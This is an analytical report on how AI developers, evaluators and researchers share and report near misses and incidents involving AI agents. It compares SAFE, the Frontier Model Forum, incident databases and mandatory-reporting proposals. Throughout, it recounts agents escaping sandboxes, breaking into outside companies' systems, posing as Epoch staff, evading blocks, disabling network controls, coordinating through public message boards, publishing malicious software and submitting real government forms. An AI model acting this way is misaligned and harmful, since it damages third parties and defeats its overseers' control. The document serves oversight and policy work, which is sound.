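- gets into or exploits another organisation's system without authorization
- breaches confidential information
- keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorized

They would also report "certain near misses". How much this adds depends on which near misses count. An agent's attack on another company that a firewall blocks would be an obvious candidate. The failed escape at OpenAI on 8 May never reached anyone else's system, so it would count only if the rule covered attempts that stay inside the developer's own network.

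The draft specifies that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and that an event remains reportable even if the agent believed its surroundings were simulated. This would have mattered in Anthropic's case, where Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software after convincing itself that the setting was staged. Without such a rule, a developer might have dismissed the event as confusion about a test.

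Members would have to keep the agent's prompts, its tool calls, and records of the permissions and credentials it had. Cybersecurity Dive gives some of the deadlines and Axios gives the others:

| Deadline | What a member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| 4 business days | Send SAFE a first, confidential report |
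| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate |
| 90 days | Provide an update on repairs |

These deadlines would not have required Anthropic or OpenAI to report the summer's break-ins much sooner, assuming that the clock starts when the developer learns of the event. Anthropic found its incidents on 24 July, so its confidential report would have been due on 30 July, the day it told the public. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in a day after tracing it to its agents.

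Google knew about the Gemini break-ins by 31 July at the latest, so SAFE would have expected a confidential report by 6 August and a public one by 30 August. Google did not confirm the break-ins until 18 September. However, the public report is due only "when appropriate", and members could delay it for security, legal or investigative reasons, as Google might have done. In that case, the main benefit would have come from the confidential report, which would have let SAFE compare Gemini's behaviour with Claude's six weeks before anyone else could.

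### Legal protection and the flight recorder

Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that the programme follows the model of the ASRS. He compared an agent's harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and can record everything the agent does, to an aircraft's flight recorder. But flight recorders mainly help investigators such as the NTSB work out what caused a crash, while the ASRS relies on people to describe events that may have left no other record. SAFE would need both logs and human reports, because a harness can log a blocked connection but someone still has to recognise it as a near miss and report it.

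SAFE also lacks an equivalent of the penalty waiver that gives pilots a personal reason to file. Axios reports that SAFE has no formal safe harbour, so a company that sent it a detailed account of its agent breaking into a competitor's server could not be sure the account would stay out of a lawsuit. The alliance could not offer complete protection anyway, because a private body's promise of confidentiality does not stop a court or regulator from demanding documents.

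The alliance is instead relying on the habits of the cybersecurity industry, where companies routinely exchange information about attackers. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, said there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. That experience is encouraging but may not carry over, because a company that shares details of an attack is usually its victim, while a developer under SAFE would often be reporting what its own agent did to somebody else. Such a report is much more embarrassing and could expose the developer to claims for damages.

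SAFE could be more useful than the Forum after a report arrives. The Linux Foundation suggests that SAFE could publish reusable tests, detection rules and reference configurations, where appropriate. Another developer could run such a test on its own machines without knowing which company had the original failure. This would make it considerably easier for a second company to make a change, which is the last step from event to lesson. Reviews would cover the whole system around an agent, including tools, monitoring, staff and suppliers, so Irregular's open connection would be well within scope.

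### Who has joined, and where the proposal stands

The alliance has more than 120 members. They include Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Hugging Face, according to ITmedia's *「AIエージェントはモデルだけじゃない」* (2026). Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI are not on the alliance's list. Microsoft and Amazon are therefore the only two of the Forum's six members in the alliance, and they are also the only two that had not disclosed a break-in at Irregular.

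At a conference in Prague in October, someone asked Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, whether the alliance was only symbolic. He pointed to the number of participants. When asked why OpenAI was missing, he said that several big companies had not signed and that the Linux Foundation was still vetting "hundreds and hundreds" of applicants, but he did not say whether OpenAI had applied.

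A large membership is not a good answer to this criticism. The railway system modelled on the ASRS struggled because few companies joined. SAFE could have many members and still receive few reports about frontier models, because the companies that train most of them, and that see failed escapes in their own logs, would be absent. Members could partly make up for this by reporting what happens when they use other companies' models. As a victim, Hugging Face could also have reported the July intrusion before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. Neither kind of report would have revealed the attempt of 8 May.

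Weatherford also said that Nvidia wanted "to get ahead of the conversation" about new laws on AI. So the alliance has a political purpose as well as a technical one, and a company that opposes mandatory rules has an interest in showing that a voluntary exchange can work. The draft proposes independent governance to guard against control by any one company. Axios reports that government agencies could attend only as "non-controlling observers".

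SAFE is still a proposal. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* lists it as the current request for comments. There is no public sign that the alliance has launched the exchange or that anyone has reported a near miss through it.

### What public databases can see

The AI Incident Database, a research project, held 1,597 incident records on 27 July 2026. The OECD's monitor is much larger because it gathers news stories mostly automatically. In 2025 it was adding about 330 reports a month, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. That year the non-profit MITRE opened a site where companies can confidentially report attacks on AI systems. Its examples include model tampering and voice cloning, so, like the Forum, it deals mainly with malicious people.

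*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and a third collection. Removing duplicates and reports in which no harm had occurred left 9,001 incidents since 2016, about two-thirds of which came only from the OECD monitor. The databases differ in size because they collect and group reports differently, so a larger total does not mean that a database's editors found more danger.

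In principle, both the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor have room for near misses. In practice, an event has to become public before either can record it, and three groups of people could make that happen:

- The developer can announce it. OpenAI did not discuss the attempt of 8 May until its agents had broken into Hugging Face.
- A victim can notice it, though a near miss often has no victim.
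- A journalist can hear about it from an insider, which is how Google's and Meta's cases first came out.

If none of these happens, the event is missing from the database, and users can't tell that it is missing. Allmendinger and colleagues note that media-based collections overrepresent large companies in English-speaking countries. A well-known developer may therefore have a long list of incidents partly because reporters pay attention to it.

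Even when an event becomes public, the delay can be long. A database that relied on published reports could not record Google's break-ins until September, but developers that wanted to check their own tests needed the information in July.

### Looking for the same incidents in company filings

Companies listed on a US stock exchange must tell investors in public filings about material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. Misleading statements in these filings carry legal penalties, so the filings might provide a check on databases that depend on news reports. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) tested how often known incidents appear in the filings.

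The researchers began with 1,389 events from the AI Incident Database dated between 2019 and 2026. They could match 307 of these to 21 listed US companies, with Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounting for 238. They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the 12 months after the incident and recorded the most specific disclosure they found.

| Most specific disclosure in the filings | Incidents |
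|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 |
| Only a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit or settlement | 3 |
| General language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

By this measure, companies disclosed seven of the 307 incidents, or 2.3%. The general language was often only loosely relevant. It matched both the technology and the type of harm in just 84 of the 278 cases. To check their search, Chincholikar and Chawla read the full filings for 40 of the incidents they had counted as undisclosed, and found no disclosures they had missed.

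The other 300 incidents were already public, so the study does not show that companies hid them. The companies may have discussed them in blog posts or press releases, which the study did not cover, and many were probably too small to matter to investors. The seven that did appear mostly involved large costs or formal legal action. One of them, at General Motors' self-driving subsidiary Cruise, had a reported impact of about $478 million. Severe incidents seemed slightly more likely to appear than minor ones (two of 42, against four of 215), but seven disclosures are too few to tell.

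A near miss normally costs the company little and leads to no lawsuit, so it is even less likely to appear in a filing than the incidents in this study were. The study also started from events already in a database, so it could not find any that outsiders had never heard about. It left out private companies, which were involved in 243 of the excluded incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic are both private, so filings for investors offer no check on two of the developers that matter most here.

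Allmendinger and colleagues reached a similar result with 1,901 incidents and a different method, in which AI models labelled the incidents and filings and people checked samples. Companies reported 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%, in their filings. The study also found that companies now warn about risks in general terms more often. The share of incidents for which companies did not mention the relevant type of risk, either before or after, fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

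### How the three compare

| | Frontier Model Forum agreement | SAFE, as proposed | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can submit | Six member companies | Members, including developers, cloud providers, researchers and infrastructure operators | Editors compile records from public reports |
| Who can read | The six members | SAFE receives confidential reports; the public gets recommendations and some preliminary reports | Anyone |
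| Near misses in scope | Yes, if they fit one of three categories | Certain near misses | Yes, but only once they are public |
| Must participants report? | No | Yes, under the terms of membership | No |

The long-horizon model's GitHub escape illustrates these differences. OpenAI could have told the other five members of the Forum about it in June as an example of model autonomy. Those members could then have looked for similar behaviour, but Irregular, Hugging Face and the UK AI Security Institute would not have heard about it. If SAFE had existed and OpenAI had been a member, it would have been unclear whether OpenAI had to report the escape, because the model broke out of OpenAI's own sandbox and then used a public website without hacking it. SAFE could have turned a report into a test for any member to run.

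Although the model's post was public, the AI Incident Database could not have recorded it as an incident until OpenAI explained how the model had come to publish it.

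## Informal sharing among researchers and evaluators

In October 2026, AI agents that the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs was testing tried to break into the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. The two organisations handled the problem between themselves, then each published an account of it on the same day in November. Informal sharing worked unusually well in this case, though the incident repeated mistakes that another evaluator had written about in August.

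### The tests on Epoch's website

Trajectory wanted to see whether agents would take unauthorized actions when they had a task they could not complete. It asked them to find the official answers to ten problems in FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics test for AI models, according to Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni*. The problems did not exist, and Trajectory repeatedly told the agents not to give up. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* counts three events, which probably match the three phases that TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* describes:

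| October 2026 | Arrangement with Epoch | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October | None | About 40 agents looked for administrators' credentials and private test records |
| 23 October | Tests on a local copy of the site | Some agents realised it was a copy and got back to the real site, despite further blocks |
| From 26 October | Epoch agreed to tests with internet access | Agents sent more than 65,000 requests to a decoy and again posed as staff |

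Epoch noticed the first wave as it happened. It opened a channel through which the agents could write to its staff and received 487 messages in three hours, some from agents posing as Epoch employees. The decoy, a fake entry point to Epoch's data, received 36,411 requests in the same period. These numbers are better evidence of the agents' persistence than of the danger to Epoch, because the decoy was harmless to attack.

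Trajectory found the activity separately, by reading the agents' transcripts, and warned Epoch the next morning. By comparison, OpenAI and Hugging Face took a week after the July break-in ended to work out that they were investigating the same event.

Epoch reports that the agents accessed no private data, so the first event was a near miss. The second event counts as an incident if breaching a control is enough to make it one, because the agents got past measures meant to keep them off the live site.

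### What each organisation admitted

Trajectory acknowledged that it ran the first tests without Epoch's consent and relied on the model's built-in safeguards without enough monitoring of its own. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, adds that Trajectory's account described a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. On 2 November, Trajectory suspended all its tests of this kind until it had assessed the risks and added safeguards. It now recommends fully isolated environments even for tests unrelated to hacking, and is preparing guidance for others, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*.

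Neither TecnoAndroid nor Neely describes a comparable admission by Epoch, which was mainly the target. Epoch did disclose that it had not independently verified which models were involved. The identification of Google's Gemini 4 Argon came from Trajectory. Epoch's most debatable decision was to allow more tests with internet access days after the agents had got around several blocks. Trajectory also ran tests with no network, in which agents tried to disable a fake control on internet access and succeeded in all three complete runs. At least some of what Trajectory wanted to learn therefore did not require a live website.

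Neely argues that both organisations were honest because each knew the other would publish. This is plausible, because Epoch could have used its logs to contradict a vague account from Trajectory. But he offers no direct evidence of their motives, and he concedes that both had reputational reasons to be open. His claim that no regulator required the accounts is better supported. The reporting duties in California and New York apply to developers, so they would not have covered an evaluation firm.

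Punto Informatico reports that Google was told about the tests, but that nobody outside the company knows whether it improved its safeguards.

### Epoch's three standards

Epoch proposed three minimum standards for evaluators, which Neely summarises as informed consent before a test, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterwards. Each addresses a failure in October. Trajectory could have asked Epoch beforehand, because the task led directly to Epoch's website. Live monitoring could have alerted Trajectory on the day.

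Consent works less well when agents choose their own targets. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) could not have asked permission from people its agents had not yet chosen to deceive. Isolation therefore matters more than consent in open-ended tests. Full reporting also needs a recipient, and a public post is the obvious choice only while the evaluator is willing to accept the embarrassment.

The need for monitoring was already known by October. After its own failed test in July, AISI published its *Incident Report* in early August, about eleven weeks before Trajectory's agents reached Epoch. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, AISI advised other evaluators to give agents internet access only when there is a reason for it, watch tests as they run, and design them on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its remit.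 AISI also noted that nearly impossible tasks might have pushed its agents to be more "creative".

Trajectory deliberately used an impossible task, so it had reason to expect trouble. Its agents turned a shared store of software packages into a message board, much as OpenAI's agents had done before the Hugging Face break-in. It is not known whether Trajectory's staff had read the earlier accounts. Either they had, and reading them was not enough to prevent a similar incident, or a free public report by a leading evaluator had not reached a small firm doing very similar work.

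### Private conversations and changes of job

Trajectory's warning to Epoch is one of the few private warnings on record, and outsiders know of it only because both sides wrote about it. In private exchanges, as in the airlines' closed meetings, people can ask questions at once and voice suspicions they cannot yet prove. But these exchanges leave outsiders nothing to read, so it is hard to tell how often staff at rival developers discuss near misses. The public record of 2026 contains no clear example, though such discussions may have been kept private.

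Confidentiality terms can limit how far informal remarks spread, even when outside evaluators hear them. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, but they cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. An engineer's offhand remark about a model's failed escape could therefore guide Apollo's investigation but never appear in its report.

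People also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. A researcher who has seen an agent get around its limits will know what to look for at the next employer, including habits that nobody thought worth writing down. But the researcher may still owe the old employer confidentiality, and the lesson reaches only one new organisation at a time.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, sees movement between developers and evaluators mainly as a conflict of interest. He criticises the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators, because their employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator who hopes to be hired or invited back has a reason to be lenient. He focuses on bias and says little about learning, but someone who knows a developer well enough to understand its near misses is also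 more likely to have friends or a future job there. No documented near-miss lesson from 2026 can be traced to a change of job.

### Posts and conference talks

Informal posts often convey doubt better than official reports do. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three people who investigated the Hugging Face break-in for METR, wrote on X in August that the AI agents he had used to analyse transcripts often produced work that was "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) rightly counts this against the investigation, and METR's own report gave a similar warning. But another investigator planning to use the same method would also want to know about these problems.

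A public post can also let other people continue the investigation. In *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, the outside researchers who found OpenAI's agents on a German wiki published their data with personal information removed, rebuilt deleted pages from the edit history and invited others to analyse the result. They called their explanation a "best guess" and noted that they could not see the agents' private reasoning, which OpenAI held. They were also unsure whether the agents were being trained or tested.

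This sharing prompted the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, to check whether agents had affected its own sites in a similar way. It found edits by OpenAI's agents, as Willison (2026) noted in his running log of such events. The activity on the German wiki had already ended in early July. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote a report on agents' activity on the open web, told Axios for *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) that OpenAI should have reported the incident immediately.

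Volunteers have since made such searches almost routine. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* collects posts about agents found on the public internet, including two from 14 October. One described agents trying to get past websites' checks for automated visitors, though it was not established that any succeeded. The other described what may be a new task, whose model and operator were unknown. These are near misses, or perhaps only oddities, that a developer might never have announced. But an operator cannot be warned until someone identifies it, and nobody has a duty to do so.

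Some voluntary posts come months after the incident. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave access to METR's account for running public AI models. On 31 August, at least five months later, METR (2026) described this theft and a second security incident because it thought others would benefit from knowing what such attacks look like. It believed the attackers had not reached any sensitive information. Outsiders carried out these attacks, not AI agents. In the same post, METR wrote that a first scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

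Conference talks let speakers tell specialists about a failure before a full report is ready. OpenAI's Black Hat talk, for instance, covered the spring escapes that METR's more formal investigation left out. However, if nobody films a talk or writes it up, others have little to check.

Smaller events can draw on information from several developers. Trajectory Labs, which may or may not be the same group as Trajectory, advertised a talk on a METR pilot study in a listing titled *Could Frontier Labs’ Internal Agents Already Go Rogue?* Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had given METR non-public information for the study. An evaluator who has worked with four competing developers can spot a pattern that none of them can see alone, but can share only what all four allow.

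### Lessons inside technical documents

Developers sometimes describe a close call in the documentation of a new model. In September 2024, OpenAI's system card for o1 (the safety document released with the model) described a hacking exercise in which the target machine failed to start. The model found a misconfiguration in the test's infrastructure and used it to get the answer anyway. A task that could not be done as intended and a weakness in the test set-up were also central to the Hugging Face break-in 22 months later.

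The description was public, permanent and fairly detailed, unlike most conversations. But it was a short passage in a long document about something else, so a reader looking for ways to secure a test environment might never have opened the document. Nobody had the job of checking whether other developers had fixed the same problem.

Anthropic made a similar aside in a research post on designing safety tests. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic said it had "hardened" its test environments after its own incidents, temporarily stopped many tests that gave models internet access, and begun watching web-search tests live. People who design tests are the right audience for this, and more of them may have read it in the post than would have in an incident report. The aside does not show whether these changes work.

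### How little anyone has measured

There is no count of how many near misses are shared through any of these channels, or of how often a listener changes something as a result. Longpre and Appel (2025) write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many independent researchers do not report the flaws they find, or tell only one developer when several are affected, but they do not give a figure. They propose a standard report form, legal protection for researchers acting in good faith, and a coordination centre to send each report to everyone affected. These changes would make the channel considerably more formal.

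Even the number of events is uncertain. The Mitiga executive who wrote in TechRadar estimated that there were probably more than 80, while developers had disclosed roughly 30. Researchers could learn something by asking developers where they first heard of a problem they later fixed. The answers would be incomplete, because people forget and companies like to credit themselves, but they would be better than the current guesswork.

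### Why rivals share know-how

Rival companies sometimes help one another without a formal agreement. For *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1987), Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, interviewed staff at US steel minimills (plants that make steel from scrap). He found that engineers at most of these companies routinely gave proprietary production know-how to engineers at competing ones. An engineer with a problem would ask someone he knew at a rival company. That engineer would help if the information was not vital to his own company, and expected help in return.

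Von Hippel explained this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by not cooperating but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose two companies each know one useful thing. Each piece of knowledge is worth *v* to any company that has it, plus an extra *e* if no other company has it. If neither shares, each gets *v* + *e*. If both share, each gets 2*v*, so sharing is better for both whenever *v* is greater than *e*. A company that takes its rival's knowledge and gives nothing back gets the most, 2*v* + *e*, but it can do that only while the rival keeps sharing, which is why the engineers' long acquaintance mattered.

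For lessons about containing agents, *e*, the value of being the only one to know something, is probably small. A developer wins few customers by having exclusive knowledge of how agents escape a particular kind of sandbox. On this reasoning, AI developers ought to share such lessons readily.

Steel engineers were mostly trading solutions, whereas a near-miss report describes a failure. Sharing one also brings embarrassment and legal risk, *c*, so it is worthwhile only if *v* is greater than *e* + *c*. A developer may be willing to explain how it monitors its agents but not what the agents did that prompted the monitoring. Von Hippel's evidence also came from interviews in one industry and concerned production know-how rather than safety. It shows that competitors can be candid with each other, but AI developers may still not be candid about their mistakes.

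### Blameless post-mortems

Software engineers try to make it safer to admit mistakes by holding blameless post-mortems. John Allspaw described the practice at the online marketplace Etsy in *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012). Engineers who contributed to a failure explain what they did, saw and assumed, without fear of punishment. Allspaw reasoned that the people who made a mistake know the most about it, and that their actions usually seemed sensible to them at the time. He argued that punishing them would teach others to leave out useful details.

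Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes a more structured version. Teams decide in advance which events call for a post-mortem, such as data loss or a monitoring failure. They write down the causes and the follow-up work, have experienced colleagues review the draft, and share it widely within the company. Both works draw on the experience of people who favour the method, and neither compares teams that use it with similar teams that do not.

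Blameless review suits much of what went wrong in 2026. For Trajectory's oversight gap, asking why the tests depended on one person being at work is more useful than focusing on the absent manager. A blameless review at OpenAI would ask what information the on-call team had in June when it advised that a suspicious run could continue.

A company can promise not to punish its own engineers, but it cannot promise that customers, courts or newspapers will be as forgiving. TecnoAndroid reports that California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, alleging more than 80 episodes in which it lost control of its agents. Lawyers at other developers are likely to have the suit in mind when they read the next draft post-mortem, whether or not it relies on OpenAI's own accounts of the episodes.

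### Who gets left out

Embarrassment affects what authors include as well as whether they publish. Irregular, for instance, shared a lesson any evaluator can use when it explained that it usually checks whether the fictional company names in its tests belong to real companies, and that this check had missed a little-known website. But Blaze Media's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) points out that Irregular did not say how many real-world attacks there were.

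Informal sharing also favours people who are already known in the field. Epoch was an unusually well-placed target because it studies AI models, noticed the agents within hours, and was dealing with a firm that knew whom to contact. The German wiki's moderators deleted some of the agents' posts, but the public explanation of the activity came from outside researchers. A small business that finds strange entries in its logs may not suspect an AI agent.

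Sometimes a developer gives details of an incident only to the victim. OpenAI told dozens of third parties that its models might have bypassed their security or otherwise affected them, and it published anonymised summaries. In *What Also Happened*, a newsletter issue that pieces together the scattered disclosures, thezvi complains that OpenAI lets the affected parties decide whether to go public. Giving them that choice makes sense because a victim may need time to repair its systems. But each victim sees only its own case, and few have much to gain by publicising it.

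### Whether formality silences candid talk

A defender of informal channels could reply that rules would destroy what makes them useful. If Greenblatt had needed OpenAI's approval to share his doubts, he might have kept them to himself. The researchers who found the wiki would have struggled to fill in a form asking for the cause, the operator and the harm, because they knew none of these for certain. A formal agreement can also make talk less useful to outsiders, as the restriction on what Apollo can publish shows. Such an agreement may also make employees more careful about what they say if they expect their employer to review it.

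The argument holds for the first hours and days, when people need to compare half-formed suspicions, but it is weaker as an objection to written rules in general. The ASRS, aviation's voluntary register, has detailed rules and still receives candid reports from pilots, and Google's post-mortems have set triggers and reviewers. In both, the rules protect the person who speaks. People seem to stay silent because they fear what the reader can do to them, and a public post on X doesn't protect them from that.

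Informal sharing also requires outsiders to trust people they may not know. Ajeya Cotra, another of METR's three investigators, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment. One researcher may sincerely assure another that a problem is under control, but other developers and the owner of the next website the agents find cannot examine that assurance.

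## The dispute over making near-miss reports compulsory

A legal duty to report near misses would replace private assurances with records that somebody outside the company can check. In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, whose six members would have to file many of the reports, argued for keeping near misses in voluntary channels. GovAI argued in September that mandatory registers should include them. The Hugging Face break-in, which provided the year's best evidence, happened between those dates, so the Forum could not take it into account.

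### The case for voluntary channels

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between sharing information and reporting incidents. Companies share information continuously and in several directions so that all of them can learn. They report an incident when it meets set criteria, usually to an authority that oversees them, and the information flows one way. The Forum thinks near misses generally belong with sharing because they are mainly useful for learning. It presented the same distinction at NIST's workshop two days after publishing it.

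The Forum expects that if the law covers every anomaly, officials will have trouble finding the few reports they need to act on. If the wording is vague, companies will interpret it differently and nobody will be able to compare their reports. A reporting duty also does not give the recipient the staff and procedures it needs to respond. In aviation, for example, the FAA had data on thousands of close encounters near Washington but failed to act on the pattern before the 2025 collision.

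The Forum also worries that a company will share less if it expects a regulator, a court or a rival to use its words against it. It therefore wants lawmakers to avoid rules under which telling other companies about a failure triggers a duty to report it. It predicts that companies will otherwise "rationally limit what they share".

These are serious arguments, but the Forum does not estimate how many reports a broader duty would produce, and its members have an interest in avoiding such a duty. The objection about triggers is also weaker than it looks, because a well-drafted duty would depend on what the agent did, whether or not the company had told its rivals. Sharing would matter only as evidence of when the company knew about the event. Lawmakers could stop regulators from using it as evidence, but that would make it easier for a company to warn five rivals about a serious failure without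 telling the government.

### The case for a duty

GovAI's policy brief, by Zaheed Kara, points out that the public did not learn of the 2026 incidents through the reporting duties that several jurisdictions already had. It concludes that those duties have important gaps, and it makes seven recommendations:

1. Include near misses in mandatory regimes. OpenAI might then have had to report the failed escape of 8 May, provided that staff had noticed it.
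2. Cover events during training, evaluation and internal use. The attack on Hugging Face and the break-ins at Irregular all happened during tests, and lawyers disagree about whether EU law covers tests of unreleased models.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. METR's investigation at OpenAI depended on the company's consent.
4. Require more reliable attribution, meaning ways to tell whose agent did something. Hugging Face knew within days that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but not which company's.
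5. Specify what data developers must preserve. A look-back review can find only what the logs still contain.
6. Pilot safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and make sure that lessons reach the rest of the industry.

The recommendations depend on one another. A near miss has no victim who would keep evidence, so the first recommendation is worth little without the fifth. The sixth addresses some of the Forum's concern about candour, and the seventh addresses the complaint that regulators receive reports without sharing information in return.

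Other writers had already argued for stronger duties in July. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, points out that OpenAI chose the model, the goals and conditions of the test, and which safeguards to leave off. He argues that voluntary practices cannot replace public rules when others bear the consequences of such choices. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, also treat the break-in as evidence for better information-sharing requirements. Because the break-in harmed another company, it supports a duty to report incidents more directly than a duty to report near misses. The case for reporting near misses also depends on the argument that the earlier failed escapes could have served as warnings.

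### Hybrid systems

A third option is to require some reports and invite others. Dixon and Frase propose this in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, written for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, after looking at incident databases in other sectors. Their system would combine mandatory reports from organisations, voluntary reports, and reports from citizens, and an independent agency would investigate.

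Whether a hybrid system settles the dispute depends on which near misses, if any, must be reported. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* quotes one supporter of a federal database who would require reports of deaths, disruption to critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Reporting near misses and operational failures would be voluntary. This hybrid would give the Forum nearly everything it wants. A hybrid closer to GovAI's position would require a report whenever an agent got past a control, and leave blocked attempts and unexplained oddities to voluntary channels. Sidhu and colleagues treat both the scope of mandatory reporting and the best way to support voluntary reporting outside it as open research questions.

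*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) compares frontier AI with nuclear power and aviation and calls for a legally mandated system, but only for incidents after deployment. Such a law would still have missed most of the events that prompted GovAI's brief.

Voluntary and citizen channels would remain necessary even if frontier developers had a broad duty to report near misses. Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available AI models running on local machines could power a computer worm, a program that spreads itself between devices, which adapted its strategy as it spread. If someone released such a worm and it failed, the people who noticed would probably have no connection to the company that trained the model.

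### How many events there are

The best-known evidence on the number of incidents comes from Axios, where *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models did things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. If companies had to report all of these, the Forum's fear of buried signals would seem justified.

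The figure is plausible but unconfirmed. Mills attributes it to unnamed sources, and the OpenAI spokesperson she quotes neither confirms nor disputes it. Mother Jones' headline, *AI companies say they're investigating tens of thousands of rogue bot incidents* (2026), attributes the claim to the companies, but the article relies on the Axios report.

The total is also not a count of near misses. According to Mills, it includes successful and unsuccessful attempts to get around guardrails, both in internal tests and in the real world. Some of the tests were similar to red-teaming, and most of the events had caused no known harm in the real world. When an agent tries to get around a guardrail in a sealed test designed to see whether it will, the developer learns something useful, but the agent may never have come close to hurting anyone.

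Anthropic's own figures show how much the number of reportable events depends on the definition. Mills reports that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in experiments where it could not finish the task any other way. In Anthropic's look-back review in July, only six of about 141,000 cybersecurity runs had led to an incident. The rate in the escape experiments was about 350 times as high, though the comparison is rough because the models and tests were different. Still, a duty to report every attempt would produce far more reports than a duty to report agents that reached someone else's systems.

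### What each threshold would deliver

Suppose one developer's monitoring flags 20,000 events in a year (the numbers here are invented). Staff find that an agent crossed a real boundary in 200 of them, for example by leaving its sandbox. In 20 of those, the agent reached the systems of an outside person or organisation. None of the events injured anyone.

| Reporting threshold | Reports in a year | What the register would miss |
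|---|---|---|
| Someone suffered an injury | 0 | Everything, including the 20 events that reached outsiders |
| An agent reached an outside party | 20 | The 180 crossings that stayed inside the company |
| An agent crossed a boundary | 200 | Attempts that failed |
| Monitoring flagged the event | 20,000 | Only what the monitoring itself missed |

If developers had to report only incidents that caused injury, the threshold California applies to a loss of control, the register would be empty in a year when agents escaped 20 times without injuring anyone. Officials could easily mistake that for good news. Requiring a report for every alert would instead give them 99 other events for each real escape.

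The Forum's objection is strong against a duty to report every alert but weak against a boundary-crossing threshold, because handling every alert would take far more staff time. If an official spends four hours on each report and works 1,700 hours a year, 20,000 reports a year would require about 47 officials for a single developer. Two hundred reports would take less than half of one official's time, and 20 would take two weeks.

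Sorting will not be perfect. Suppose the developer's screening catches 95% of the real crossings but also passes on 1% of the other 19,800 events. The register would then receive 388 reports, of which 190 would be real and 198 mistaken. Officials could still cope with that number, though the mistaken reports would waste their time. The developer would do most of the sorting, but it needs to do that anyway to find out whether its agents are getting out.

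The 180 internal crossings are worth recording because they can reveal a change before outsiders notice it. If total crossings doubled to 400 the next year while a better firewall kept the number reaching outsiders at 20, a register of boundary crossings would show that the developer was relying much more heavily on its last barrier, whereas a register with an outside-party threshold would show no change.

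Even the boundary-crossing threshold would exclude OpenAI's failed escape of 8 May. If 600 of the remaining 19,800 events were genuine attempts that failed, a threshold that included them would produce 800 reports. A regulator could keep this manageable by asking for a full report of each crossing and a quarterly summary of failed attempts, grouped by cause because a single misconfigured server might account for hundreds of them.

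Hoefer describes a real case in which Anthropic asked a test model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026, and the department processed none of them. The case would not count under an injury threshold, but it would count under either of the next two. The register would also need a rule on whether to record one event or 20.

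### Candour under threat of liability

Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia, thinks rapid disclosure should be policymakers' main goal. In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026), he says the worst outcome would be for companies to hide weaknesses because they fear automatic punishment or unwarranted shutdowns. His colleague Chris Parker compares the problem to product recalls, because companies sometimes discover defects that neither customers nor regulators can see.

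The recall analogy suits near misses particularly well, but it also shows why voluntary reporting may not be enough. A carmaker knows that a fault in cars already on the road may come to light through accidents, whereas a developer whose agent tries and fails to escape from a test may reasonably expect that nobody outside the company will ever know.

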